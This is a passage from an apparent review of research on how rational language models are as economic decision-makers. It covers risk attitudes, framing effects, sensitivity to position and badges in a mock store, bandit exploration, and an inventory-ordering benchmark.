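In most of the questions, the model saw a list of 20 or 100 payoffs drawn from the gamble instead of stated odds such as "70 percent chance of 100". Ge and colleagues call the resulting change in behavior the description-history gap. Psychologists have studied a related gap in people for two decades. People tend to give rare events too much weight when they read the odds and too little when they learn from experience. Yechiam and Tarabeih cite studies that found the same in language models.

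When given lists of past payoffs instead of stated odds, every commercial model moved away from risk-neutral choices. The shift was small for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, somewhat larger for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and large for the conversational models. Most open reasoning models also shifted a lot, so the training that made them good with stated odds carried over only in part. People, by contrast, moved closer to maximizing expected value. The lists were not too long for the models, since even 100 payoffs fill only a tiny part of their context windows, and many models did better with 100 payoffs than with 20.

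A history of payoffs also gives less information than stated odds. In pair 1, the expected values differ by only 0.36, while single payoffs vary between 0 and 100. Even a model that perfectly averaged two histories of 20 payoffs would pick the worse gamble nearly half the time, and hardly less often with 100 payoffs. But this noise affects every model equally, so it can't explain why the conversational models shifted so much more.

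A shopkeeper is always in the second situation, because she has only past sales to go by and nobody tells her that a product has a 5 percent chance of selling 40 units tomorrow. Suppose a shop sells 40 umbrellas on a stormy day and none on other days, and one day in twenty is stormy, so it sells two a day on average. There is a 36 percent chance that 20 days of records contain no storm, and an agent that relied on those records would stop stocking umbrellas. Real records are also harder to learn from than the lists in the experiment, because a shop that sold out at 40 has no record of the customers who came later, and last month's sales depend on last month's prices. A model's score on gambles with stated odds is therefore weak evidence of how well it will order stock.

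### Tastes and beliefs

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, tested preferences and beliefs separately. They asked 12 models from 2022 to 2024 16 classic questions, a hundred times each. The models came from four families, each represented by a large, then-recent model, a smaller version and a predecessor. None was a reasoning model, and all are now several generations old.

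Six questions concerned preferences. Besides loss aversion, probability weighting and the twin questions about 1,000 and 2,000, they covered judging each gamble in isolation, disliking unknown odds, and being more impatient about today than about next year. The other ten concerned beliefs, such as the gambler's fallacy (thinking tails is due after a run of heads) and trusting a small sample as much as a large one. Bini and colleagues classified each answer as rational, as the typical human mistake, or as something else.

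| Model | Preference questions with mostly human-like answers, of 6 | Belief questions with mostly rational answers, of 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 3 | 8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 5 |

On belief questions, the large recent models gave rational answers about 41 percentage points more often than their predecessors and 24 points more often than the smaller versions. But on preference questions, they did so 23 points less often than their predecessors and 33 points less often than the smaller versions.

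The results on preferences come from only six questions, and the labels are debatable. For the twin questions, Bini and colleagues counted answers as rational only if the model took the sure sum both times. Choosing the coin toss both times is just as consistent, but they labeled it "other". The comparison by size is also questionable for OpenAI's models, because they treated GPT-4o as the small version of GPT-4, although it came out a year later and scored higher on a standard knowledge test.

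Two further tasks were more like business decisions. In the first, models saw a chart of 40 past values of a random series and forecast the next ones. Each value equaled a fraction ρ of the previous value plus random noise. People typically forecast as if ρ were larger than it is. A shopkeeper who did this would expect too much of yesterday's rush to continue. The smaller models made the same error. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the next value about right, but when they forecast five steps ahead, they overestimated how long a swing would last. Telling them the type of formula behind the series made even their one-step forecasts worse.

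In the second task, models looked at price charts of 1,000 stocks and decided how much of a sum to invest in each. The past returns that stood out visually in a chart influenced the larger models' investments more than the smaller models'. Such returns also influence people.

Bini and colleagues then tried to correct the biases. Telling a model to think of itself as a rational investor who uses expected utility raised the share of rational answers by about 4 percentage points on preference questions and 3 on belief questions. Telling it to act as an ordinary retail investor lowered the share on preference questions by about 4 points. They also tested adding more detailed help to the rational-investor instruction on the three questions drawn from prospect theory. A four-step procedure for calculating expected utility made no reliable difference. A summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings,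 with an instruction to avoid those mistakes, lowered the share of rational answers by about 29 points.

They conjecture that large models pick up human tastes from training on human ratings, and get better at statistics from more data and computing power. The Olmo comparison is weak evidence against the first claim, since Ge and colleagues saw no systematic change after the stage that trains a model on preferred answers.

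### Lives saved and lives lost

The most careful test of gain and loss wording in newer models is *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, November 2026). It used four scenarios modeled on the 600 lives problem, about an outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire. Each had a version worded in gains and a mirrored one in losses. In some runs, the model could first open up to two, three or four of seven cards with further details on the two options, such as cost, timing and the worst case. Six models made 11,519 choices in total, all without a reasoning step.

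| Model | Safe choices, gain wording, no cards | Safe choices, loss wording, no cards | Gap in points, no cards | Gap in points, up to four cards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 23% | 60 | 66 |

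Without cards, every model chose the gamble more often when the wording was about losses, as people do. A group of 198 students showed a 19-point gap when they opened at most one card. That figure isn't directly comparable with the models' results, because the students always saw the gain scenarios first and never saw the mirrored versions.

The cards helped most models, but the reason is unclear. Chandramouli and Gernand note that most of the details on the cards counted against the gamble, so the cards could have reduced gambling under loss wording without making the models less sensitive to the wording. They had also set 10 points as the largest gap they would consider unimportant, and with cards only 2 of 18 results were reliably below it.

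They left out reasoning models because Ge and colleagues had found them largely insensitive to gain and loss framing. But Ge and colleagues had turned "win 5,000" into "lose 5,000", which changes the outcome and not just the wording. They scored a chooser as consistent if it reversed its choice, because the option with the higher expected gain becomes the one with the higher expected loss. Someone who took the sure 3,500 as a gain and gambled to avoid losing 3,500 would behave as prospect theory predicts and get a perfect score, while someone who took the sure option both times out of ordinary risk aversion would get zero. This scoring may explain why people looked less sensitive to framing than conversational models did, which surprised Ge and colleagues. Neither study therefore shows how a reasoning model would answer the two versions of the 600 lives problem.

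Wording affects choices at least as much when arithmetic gives no answer. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) asked 82 models to vote as if they were people in a poll of everyone alive. Those who choose A always survive, while those who choose B die unless about half of all voters choose B. The best vote depends on what others will do and how much the voter cares about them, so expected value can't determine it without further assumptions. Models chose B in 4.3 percent of replies when the prompt stressed the reader's own survival, and in 68.8 percent when it described the same rules in terms of everyone surviving.

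### Copying people or calculating

One explanation of these results is that models repeat what people do in their training text. In an August 2026 paper, Yechiam and Tarabeih tested how far this copying goes in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, two conversational models from 2024.

In one experiment, researchers invented two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, that exchange one for one, and told the models that people prefer 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. The models then chose between a lottery that paid 10 of one currency or the other and a sure amount in a single currency. When the sure amount was 10, both options were worth the same, and in 37.5 percent of runs the models took the sure amount if it was in the popular currency but not if it was in the other. When it was 5, half the expected value of the lottery, they still did so in 17 percent of runs. In a second version, the models read that people prefer 12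 Tenits to 11 Tanas, which doesn't show that Tenits are more popular, because 12 is more than 11. The models favored Tenits about as strongly as before, and GPT-4o wrote in every run that people preferred the currency.

In the next two studies, on loss aversion, the models read about a made-up experiment in which people either avoided losses or sought gains, and then chose among coin tosses themselves. Qwen's λ was 1.74 after the first story and about 0.94 after the second. The number of participants in the made-up experiment, 10,583 or 43, made almost no difference. Finally, the models read real scientific abstracts that describe loss aversion as a bias. GPT-4o's λ was 1.09 without any reading, 1.79 after the abstract that reports strong loss aversion, and 1.04 after the one that reports hardly any. Qwen's λ differed less between the two abstracts, at 1.17 after the first and 1.05 after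 the second.

The abstracts are weaker evidence than they seem, because Yechiam and Tarabeih told the models to answer using only the information provided, so a model that followed the instruction had to rely on the abstract. The failed correction in Bini and colleagues' work is stronger evidence, because they told the models to avoid the mistakes described in the summary, and the models made more of them.

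The rival explanation is that models calculate expected value once training has made them good at it. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) offered nine models a choice between coin tosses and sure amounts, with stakes from 20 pence to 12 pounds. GPT-5.2, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5-nano took the coin toss at least 94 percent of the time when its expected value was higher than the sure amount, and at most 10 percent of the time when it was lower. λ ranged from 0.88 to 1.59 across all nine models. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) likewise puts λ at about 1 for the reasoning versions of Qwen3.

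Marks and Vollberg also asked the models to rate how winning or losing each amount would feel. When the models rated the amounts one at a time, their ratings formed curves like those in prospect theory, with each extra pound mattering less than the one before. However, most models rated gains as more intense than losses, the reverse of loss aversion. The ratings hardly helped to predict the models' choices, so a model can give ratings that resemble human feelings about money and still choose by arithmetic.

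The two explanations are compatible if models rely on copying when calculation doesn't settle the choice. Arithmetic can't settle the classic framing problems because their options have equal expected value, so the wording can determine the answer. In Marks and Vollberg's experiment, most models turned down the coin toss when it was worth exactly as much as the sure amount, which is also the cautious answer people tend to give. The popular currency had less influence once following it cost money. When GPT-4o judged all the coin tosses in a single reply, the made-up experiment swayed it only where the gain and the loss were equal.

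The fit isn't perfect. When GPT-4o judged the tosses one by one, the made-up experiment swayed it most at a loss of 5 against a gain of 6, where refusing costs 50 cents on average. Some models also seem to calculate poorly. GPT-4o-mini took the coin toss more than half the time even when it was worth less, and Llama 4 Maverick rarely took it at all. These two models were also the ones that still had large framing gaps after reading the cards in Chandramouli and Gernand's study.

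The ability to calculate may not help a model run a business, because the odds are seldom given. A model that has to estimate them first can more easily fall back on habit.

### Could the models have memorized the answers?

Kahneman and Tversky's questions appear in many textbooks, usually with the typical human answer and an explanation of why it is a mistake. A model that had memorized this material could give either the typical answer or the correct one. This problem affects Bini and colleagues' results the most, because they used the original wording of many questions. Most of their belief questions have a correct answer that a textbook would give, so recall could explain some of the large models' high scores. Recall would help less on the preference questions, because textbooks mainly describe what people choose, and this may partly explain why larger models answered those questions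 more like people do.

Ge and colleagues changed the amounts and probabilities so that their gambles resemble the classic ones without matching them. This prevents a model from reciting a memorized answer, but the model could still recognize the type of problem, and with only three pairs, the results could easily be due to luck. Memorization is a less likely explanation for Marks and Vollberg's results, because they tested a grid of small amounts and the better models were right nearly every time.

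Chandramouli and Gernand wrote new scenarios, two paraphrases of each original one, and the mirrored versions. Without cards, rewording alone changed one model's gap by up to 50 points, which is hard to explain by a single memorized response. But once GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o could read cards, nearly all of their remaining sensitivity came from the outbreak in which "400 people will die for certain", the version closest to the textbook problem. They chose the safe program there in 73 and 66 percent of runs, respectively, compared with at least 96 percent in every other scenario. The cause could be the problem's familiarity or simply the mention of death, and Chandramouli and Gernand did not test which.

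Among the tests of beliefs, Bini and colleagues' forecasting task guards best against memorized answers, because they generated every series at random and no model could have seen it before. The large models' success at forecasting one step ahead therefore probably reflects real skill, and their failure at five steps probably reflects a real limitation. Forecasting five steps ahead is closer to what a shop needs to do when it orders stock for next week.

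## Order, wording, persona and format: changes that should not matter

A shop manager who prefers one supplier's offer to another's should still prefer it when the order or labels of the offers change. Economists call this invariance. GARP tests often miss failures of invariance because they usually compare a model's answers within a single format. A model could pass in every format and still show different preferences in each. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026) lists four conditions for a rational agent: invariance to irrelevant context, logical consistency, grounding in facts and the ability to rank options.

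Some changes that look irrelevant can reasonably affect a choice. Online stores tend to put popular products near the top, so position can be a clue to quality. A job title in the prompt may rightly change a model's preferences, since a pension adviser ought to take fewer risks than a venture capitalist. To account for this, experimenters randomize the order and check consistency within one role. To test whether irrelevant options affect choices, they add an option that is worse than the others in every respect (a "dominated" option).

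### Reading a preference from one letter

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested invariance by looking at how a model produces a single letter. They offered the model pairs of investment portfolios and required it to reply with only A or B. In one pair, A had an expected return of 5 percent and a standard deviation (a measure of how much the return varies) of 10 percent, while B had 12 and 20 percent.

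A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each one, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(u_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(u_j/τ),

where u_i is the score of token i and τ is the temperature. If "A" scores 2, "B" scores 1 and everything else scores far lower, the model answers A 73 percent of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88 percent of the time at 0.5.

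Economists know this formula from the random utility model, which Daniel McFadden used in the 1970s to estimate people's tastes from their choices. In that model, each option has a fixed utility u_i. For each decision, the chooser adds a new random amount τε_i to each utility and takes the option with the highest total. If the ε_i follow a Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities are exactly those of softmax. Researchers have to infer people's utilities from their choices, but Buchanan and Foster read the scores directly from open-weight models, whose internals anyone can inspect. For most of the closed models, they asked each question 20 to 50 times and counted the answers.

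The match between the two formulas is purely mathematical. One can write any set of positive probabilities this way, including those of a model that simply likes the letter A. The scores deserve the name "utility" only if they behave like preferences, so Buchanan and Foster ran six diagnostics:

- Completeness: the model answers with one of the letters on offer.
- Reflexivity: if A and B are the same portfolio, each gets half the probability.
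- Monotonicity: a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk gets the higher probability.
- Transitivity: a model that prefers a to b and b to c, in separate questions, also prefers a to c.
- Continuity: as one portfolio gradually improves from worse than another to better, the model passes through a point of indifference.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: a dominated third portfolio leaves the odds between the first two unchanged.

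### Twelve models

In June 2026, they gave the same portfolios to twelve models, none of them set to reason before answering. Every model scored a perfect 1 on monotonicity and continuity. Completeness was above 0.9 for all except Llama 3.1 70B, which put about a quarter of its probability on tokens other than A and B. The other results varied more.

| Model | Reflexivity | Transitivity | Independence | Risk aversion β |
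| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.001 | 0.983 | 0.322 | 0.003 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.014 | 0.957 | 0.644 | 0.003 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.000 | 0.968 | 0.122 | 0.004 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.088 | 0.994 | 0.824 | 0.011 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.797 | 0.986 | 0.327 | 0.008 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 | 0.009 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.269 | 1.000 | 0.763 | 0.005 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.072 | 0.857 | 0.498 | 0.004 |
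| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.503 | 0.005 |
| GPT-4o | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.301 | 0.007 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.008 | 1.000 | 0.586 | 0.004 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.000 | 0.987 | 0.802 | 0.004 |

A reflexivity score near 0 means the model nearly always picked the same letter when the two portfolios were identical. An independence score of 0.122 means the dominated portfolio changed the odds between the other two by a factor of about 15. A model can still make the same choice after a change that large, for example if the odds fall from 10,000:1 to about 650:1. The score therefore partly measures how decisive a model is. Of the twelve models, Gemma 4 had the largest score gaps and the lowest independence score, while Llama 3.1 8B had the smallest gaps and the highest independence score.

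Buchanan and Foster write that sensitivity to position and sensitivity to the extra option go together. Their figures give little support for this, since the correlation between the two is only about 0.24.

An agent in a shop may contradict itself more often than the high transitivity scores suggest. Buchanan and Foster asked each question twice, with the portfolios swapped, and averaged out the effect of position before checking for cycles. An agent in a shop sees each list once, in one order, so the effect of position is not averaged out of its choices.

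The last column comes from fitting a utility function, V = μ − β(σ² + μ²), where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation and a higher β means more aversion to risk. For example, suppose a safer portfolio has an expected return of 6 percent and a standard deviation of 10 percent, and a riskier one has an expected return of 10 percent and a standard deviation of 25 percent. The term σ² + μ² is 136 for the safer portfolio and 725 for the riskier one, so a model prefers the riskier one if its β is below 4/589, or about 0.0068. Qwen3 14B would take the riskier portfolio, while Ministral 3 would take the safer one. All twelve models had a positive β, so all were risk averse to some degree.

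### Why order matters mostly in close calls

Listing order adds a roughly fixed amount to the score of the portfolio in one position, so it can reverse a choice only if the portfolios' own scores differ by less than that amount. For Qwen3 14B, being listed first added about 1.4 points on average. If one portfolio is better by 0.5 points, the model picks it 87 percent of the time when it is listed first, because the gap grows to 1.9 points, but only 29 percent of the time when it is listed second. If the portfolio is better by 6 points, the model picks it at least 99 percent of the time in either position.

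Buchanan and Foster's appendix shows that position sometimes decided which of two different portfolios the seven open models favored. The models favored the same slot in both orders in 14 percent of comparisons where a higher return came with higher risk, and in 42 percent of those where the fitted utility function valued both portfolios equally. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio dominated the other. These results contradict the main text, which concludes that position decides only between identical portfolios and therefore does no harm.

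Mistakes in close calls do little harm as long as the model and its principal have the same preferences. A model with a β of 0.0068 would be indifferent between the two portfolios in the example above, so their order could determine its choice. But an owner who cared only about the average return would lose four percentage points each time the model chose the safer one.

Asking for an explanation before the answer made the effect of position larger in the four small open models that Buchanan and Foster tried. It grew from 0.17 to 2.63 points in Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.38 to 1.52 in Ministral 3 and from 0.72 to 2.13 in Gemma 2. In Qwen3 8B it went from 0.30 in favor of the first slot to 1.14 in favor of the second. The explanations also made most of these models more decisive overall, but not by enough to account for the larger position effects. But order hardly affected models trained to reason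 in Ge and colleagues' gambles, so asking an ordinary model to explain itself seems to be a poor substitute for that training.

### Rewording a risk attitude, or training one

Buchanan and Foster call the preferences they measured innate and report that these preferences differ between AI companies. For the smaller models, however, β seems to depend on the prompt as well as the model. Buchanan and Foster asked the open models the same questions in two other wordings, a compact list and a slight paraphrase. Gemma 4's β stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050. Ministral 3's fell from 0.0114 to 0.0043 in both new wordings, which would be enough to make it switch to the riskier portfolio in the example. Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 0.0091 to 0.0058 with the paraphrase and to 0.0002 with the compact list, a wider range than that of all twelve models with a single wording.

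A principal who doesn't like a model's risk attitude can try to change it by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on chosen examples. Buchanan and Foster did this with Llama 3.1 8B. They picked a target β, computed the gap it implied between the scores for A and B for each pair of portfolios, and trained the model to bring its actual gap closer to the one computed. They also penalized the model for favoring a slot, answering with other tokens or reacting to dominated options.

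| | Original model | Target 0.0001 | Target 0.0045 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| β measured on new portfolios | 0.0091 | 0.000087 | 0.00456 |
| Reflexivity | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.987 |
| Transitivity | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.958 |
| Independence | 0.920 | 0.948 | 0.800 |

Both versions came very close to their targets. Going by the reported standard errors, both targets lie just outside the 95 percent confidence interval, although Buchanan and Foster state that they lie inside it. Misses this small hardly matter. The training also nearly eliminated the preference for a slot. Independence improved in one version and got worse in the other, partly because the training made the model much more decisive.

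The tests after training used new portfolios but the same kind of question, so they show that training can set a risk attitude for this task, but not that the model would order stock more boldly. The compact wording had also lowered the untrained model's β to 0.0002, close to the lower target, although its choices remained much noisier. Before relying on the trained attitude, a business owner would want to know whether it holds when the question is reworded.

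### Job titles and answer formats

An agent's system prompt often gives it a role, such as manager of a vending business. Wang and colleagues gave their four models the kinds of persona that had not changed GPT-3.5-Turbo's consistency, such as a given age or sex, and added occupations with lists of typical tasks. None of the 14 personas significantly changed any model's average CCEI, but personas did change what the models chose in the games about sharing, cooperation and risk. This fits what one would expect if a model's preferences vary between personas but remain consistent within each one.

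In contrast, a 2025 study by Wen found that expert roles such as "economist" or "biotechnology expert" substantially reduced compliance with GARP, according to Andrews. The two results may not conflict, because if a role causes many tiny violations, far fewer runs could pass GARP while the average CCEI barely changes. Differences in models and tasks may also explain the results. Until someone tests the same roles on both measures, expert roles remain only a possible source of inconsistency.

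The format of the questions had clearer effects. Wang and colleagues normally asked the 25 budget questions one at a time and kept the earlier questions and answers in view. When they put all 25 in one prompt instead, the two small models, Llama and Qwen, became less consistent, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek were as consistent as before. Menus of fixed options also lowered only the two small models' scores, but they changed the choices of all four models in about half of the games. So the larger models were consistent within each format, but their preferences sometimes differed between formats. A CCEI computed separately for each format can't detect this difference, so it is worth comparing answers across formats, as Andrews proposes to do with paraphrases.

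These effects make studies harder to compare. Wang and colleagues reviewed 12 published experiments on language models and found that three set the temperature to 0, five set it to 1 and others used something else. Some asked for open-ended answers, some offered choices and most did both. Only four reported how many replies were unusable.

### Agents in a mock store

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) gave models a task closer to a purchasing job than choosing between two portfolios by answering with one letter. They built an online store that shows eight products in two rows of four, and asked Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to look at a screenshot and buy a good product for a typical person. For each of eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines, they generated 500 versions of the page with random positions, prices, ratings,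 review counts and badges. They then fitted a random utility model of the same form as Buchanan and Foster's.

If all eight products were identical and position had no effect, each slot would get 12.5 percent of purchases. The fitted models imply very different shares.

| Model | Share of the best slot | Share of the worst slot | Price rise that moving to the top row offsets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
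| Claude Sonnet 4 | 27% (top row, second column) | 3% (bottom row, first column) | 113% |
| GPT-4.1 | 37% (top row, first column) | 4% (bottom row, third column) | 91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20% (top row, third column) | 6% (bottom row, second column) | 17% |

The last column shows how much a seller could raise its price without losing sales if its product moved from the bottom row to the top. For two of the three models, the seller could roughly double its price.

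When Allouah and colleagues replaced the page with a plain text list, the models still favored particular positions, so difficulty processing the page visually does not explain the effect. Telling the models not to let position influence them made no significant difference to the position effects in Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, it weakened the preference for the top row but strengthened the preference for the third column.

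Badges had large effects too, even though the researchers assigned them at random. For a product that would otherwise get 10 percent of purchases, an "Overall Pick" badge raised the share to 24 percent with Claude Sonnet 4, 20 percent with GPT-4.1 and 43 percent with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A "Sponsored" label lowered it to about 8 or 9 percent. A model has no way to detect that a badge is random, and in a real store a badge may carry information, so choosing by badge is easier to defend than choosing by position.

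Models also made outright mistakes in the store that they did not make with Buchanan and Foster's portfolios. In some tests, one of eight otherwise identical listings was slightly cheaper or had a slightly higher rating. GPT-4.1 missed a 1 percent discount in 9 percent of trials and a 10 percent discount in about 1 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 almost never missed a discount, but it missed a rating advantage of 0.1 stars in 29 percent of trials. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed only the smallest discount, in 1 percent of trials. When models noticed the better offer but rejected it, their explanations sometimes cited a preference for the standard price or a suspected pricing error. The dominant portfolios in Buchanan and Foster's test were better by a wide margin, which probably explains the models' perfect scores there.

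Small changes in wording also affected sales. Allouah and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite the title of one randomly chosen product in each category, using only its real features. The rewrites raised a product's share of purchases by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the buying model. Three quarters of them had no significant effect, but a few had very large effects. A desk pad whose title now began with its size and material gained 21.8 points with GPT-4.1 as the buyer, about 5 with Claude Sonnet 4 and a statistically insignificant 2 with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

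The researchers reran the main experiment about two months later, in September 2025. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 behaved much as before, while Gemini 2.5 Flash favored the top row more strongly. An earlier switch from the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash to the official one had a larger effect. The preview version slightly favored the bottom row and the official version favored the top, and the switch cut some products' market share by about 25 percentage points. A firm whose agent runs on another company's model could see similar shifts in its purchases even if the firm changed nothing in its own setup.

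Allouah and colleagues had no human shoppers for comparison, and people also favor products near the top of a list. Reusens and colleagues cite 2025 work by Cherep, Maes and Singh as evidence that language models are more susceptible than people to nudges, which are changes in how options are presented that leave the options the same. The badge results from the mock store show that a nudge can double or quadruple a product's sales to an agent, but they don't measure how much more it would sway an agent than a person.

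All three models tested in the store have since been replaced, and Allouah and colleagues left out reasoning models because they are slow. Reasoning models may do better in a store, as they did with Ge and colleagues' gambles. However, a model could usually find the better gamble by arithmetic, and there is no formula for converting a tenth of a star in a product's rating into dollars.

### Would it cost a business money?

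An agent that runs a business accumulates material in its prompt that should not affect its next decision, such as old emails, supplier lists in no particular order and results of earlier searches. The mock store results suggest that some of this material would affect the agent's purchases. None of these experiments measured a firm's profit, though, and there are reasons to expect either small or large losses.

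A clear goal reduces the effect of position. When Allouah and colleagues told the models to ignore position and put price first, the models became three to six times as sensitive to price, and the advantage of the top row shrank. It would then have offset a price increase of at most about 24 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 12 percent for GPT-4.1, compared with 113 and 91 percent before. An agent running a shop has to make money, so its task should be closer to this one than to buying toothpaste for a typical person. Even so, paying 12 percent too much for stock would wipe out many retailers' profit.

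Losses also depend on who controls the order. If a supplier list is in random order, the agent's mistakes will sometimes favor the cheap supplier and sometimes the expensive one. If a supplier can get itself to the top, all of them will favor that supplier. (This differs from a customer talking an agent into a bad deal, because the supplier doesn't have to persuade the agent of anything.)

A simulated business could measure how much profit an agent loses because its choices depend on the order of its options. Researchers would run the same agent many times from the same starting point, with the same customers, and shuffle the supplier lists, labels and irrelevant messages differently in each run. They would then compare it with a second version, in which software presents each purchasing decision to the model in several orders and carries out the most frequent answer. Both versions would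 have the same model and information, so the difference in their average profits would be the cost of sensitivity to order. The spread in the first version's profits would not be enough to measure this cost, because a model's answers vary between runs even when its prompt stays the same. In a third set of runs, the most expensive supplier would always get the position the model chooses most often, to show how much an outsider could gain by exploiting this bias.

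Firms that already use agents could run a cheaper check on their own records. They would take the exact prompt behind each past order, shuffle the parts that shouldn't matter, and ask the model again. Wherever the answer changed, they could use the invoices to find the difference in price. This check couldn't replace the full simulation because it would miss later effects, such as an overpriced order on Monday leaving too little cash for a bargain on Thursday.

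## Stating the right policy and failing to carry it out

The agents in the mock store often chose a product for its place on the page, which researchers could detect only by shuffling the page and asking again. Another kind of failure is visible in what the agent writes. It states the correct answer, or names the correct problem, and then acts as if it hadn't. Researchers call this the knowing-doing gap. It could help explain why models do well on economists' questions and badly in business, since a test that asks only for the answer would miss it. But a bad result alone doesn't prove that the gap exists. Researchers also need a record of what the model believed, which most long business simulations don't keep, and a way to work out the best action given that belief.

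### Bandits and the upper-confidence-bound rule

The simplest setting is the bandit problem, named after slot machines. A chooser has several buttons, each of which pays a random amount when pressed. Each button has its own average payoff, and the chooser doesn't know these averages. Pressing the button that has paid best so far earns money now, but trying another may reveal one that pays more. A shop has the same problem when deciding whether to give shelf space to an untested product.

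The upper-confidence-bound rule (UCB) handles this by giving each button a score and pressing the one with the highest:

score = average payoff so far + √(2 ln t / n),

where t is the total number of presses so far and n is the number of presses of that button. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, and it shrinks as the chooser learns more about the button. Suppose that after 11 presses, blue has had 4 with an average of 0.49, and green has had 7 with an average of 0.79. Blue's bonus is √(2 × 2.40/4), or about 1.09, and green's is about 0.83. Their scores are 1.58 and 1.62, so green is slightly ahead. But a button with no presses has n = 0, which makes its bonus infinite, so the rule tries every button once before it repeats any.

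### What Gemma 2 wrote and what it pressed

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, gave this problem to Gemma 2 27B, a model Google released in 2024. They told it to write out the UCB rule, compute each button's score and then choose based on the scores. The model played 64 games of 50 presses each.

To measure "knowing", they recomputed the scores from each game's history and counted the model's reasoning as correct if it gave the highest score to the right button, even if the numbers were off. To measure "doing", they classified each press as optimal if it followed the rule, greedy if it went to the best-scoring button among those already tried when the rule required another one, and "other" otherwise.

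The reasoning was correct in 87 percent of decisions. Yet even with correct reasoning, the model made the greedy choice 58 percent of the time and the optimal one only 21 percent of the time. (Elsewhere the paper gives 89 percent for correct reasoning and 64 percent for greedy choices.)

The example with blue and green comes from one of the model's replies. The model wrote that the untried buttons had infinite scores and were "highly prioritized for exploration". It then pressed green, explaining that green's score was high enough to deserve another try.

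The definitions imply that this reply is typical of the greedy errors. A greedy press can break the rule only if some button is still untried, because otherwise the best-scoring tried button is also the best-scoring button overall. So every greedy error was a failure to try something new. A model that keeps avoiding the same untried buttons repeats the same error, so the 3,200 decisions contain far fewer than 3,200 independent tests. While a button is untried, the model's reasoning can also be marked correct without any arithmetic, because the model only has to notice that the button has no presses. In the example, the model gave blue a score of 1.17 and green a score of 1.47, both well below the true scores.

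The experiment measured how closely the models followed a rule, and following it didn't always earn the most. With 20 buttons and 50 presses, Gemma 2 9B and 27B lost less money choosing in their own way than UCB did. Schmied and colleagues attribute this to the short game, which leaves a rule that tries all 20 buttons little time to profit from the results. That explanation is reasonable, but a new shop with three months of cash also has little time to profit from experimenting.

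With ten buttons, though, the models explored too little. Over 50 presses, the 9B and 27B versions tried 65 percent of the buttons on average, and they tried hardly any new ones after the tenth press. When the buttons were labeled with numbers instead of colors, the 27B version tried almost 90 percent of them. The low exploration may therefore be partly due to the labels, which are irrelevant to the task.

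Schmied and colleagues then trained the 2B and 9B versions by reinforcement learning. The models played many games, and the training made the reasoning and presses that led to higher payoffs more likely. Both versions lost less money afterwards, and the share of the ten buttons that the 2B version tried rose by 12 percentage points. An extra reward during training for each new button raised that share from about 50 to 70 percent. But making a model press every button once at the start helped more than anything else the researchers tried. Once it had some data on every button, the 27B version chose almost as well as UCB, even without reinforcement learning.

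The paper also claims that reinforcement learning narrows the knowing-doing gap, but it measured the gap in the 27B version of Gemma 2 and trained the two smaller versions. Its results therefore show that training increased exploration and payoffs, but not that it made the models' actions match their reasoning more closely. Gemma 2 also predates the spread of reasoning models, so its 58 percent is not a reliable estimate for a current model.

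### Twenty-six weeks of ordering stock

*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) tests newer models on a task closer to business. The model orders stock for a simulated electronics importer over 26 weeks, with the goal of minimizing total cost. The importer starts with 80 units of its only product and sells about 20 a week. Shipping a unit through the Suez Canal costs about 4 dollars and takes three weeks. The model can also fly in up to 20 units a week for 15 dollars each, arriving the next week. Every unit in stock or at sea costs a dollar a week, and every sale missed for lack of stock costs 20 dollars.

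Six hidden causes of trouble come and go at random. The agent never sees them directly, only their symptoms.

| Hidden cause | What can go wrong | What the agent sees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Demand | Short promotions, seasonal rises, lasting declines | Noisy sales figures and forecasts |
| Supplier | The cheapest supplier ships half an order or nothing, or closes for good | A scorecard that rates it one grade too high |
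| Freight | Rates rise to as much as four times normal | A noisy price index |
| Port | Arriving goods get stuck | Noisy waiting times |
| Quality | About 6 percent of units are defective | Noisy inspection results |
| Canal | Ships wait, then go around Africa | Exact ship counts, but a false alarm looks like the first week of a closure |

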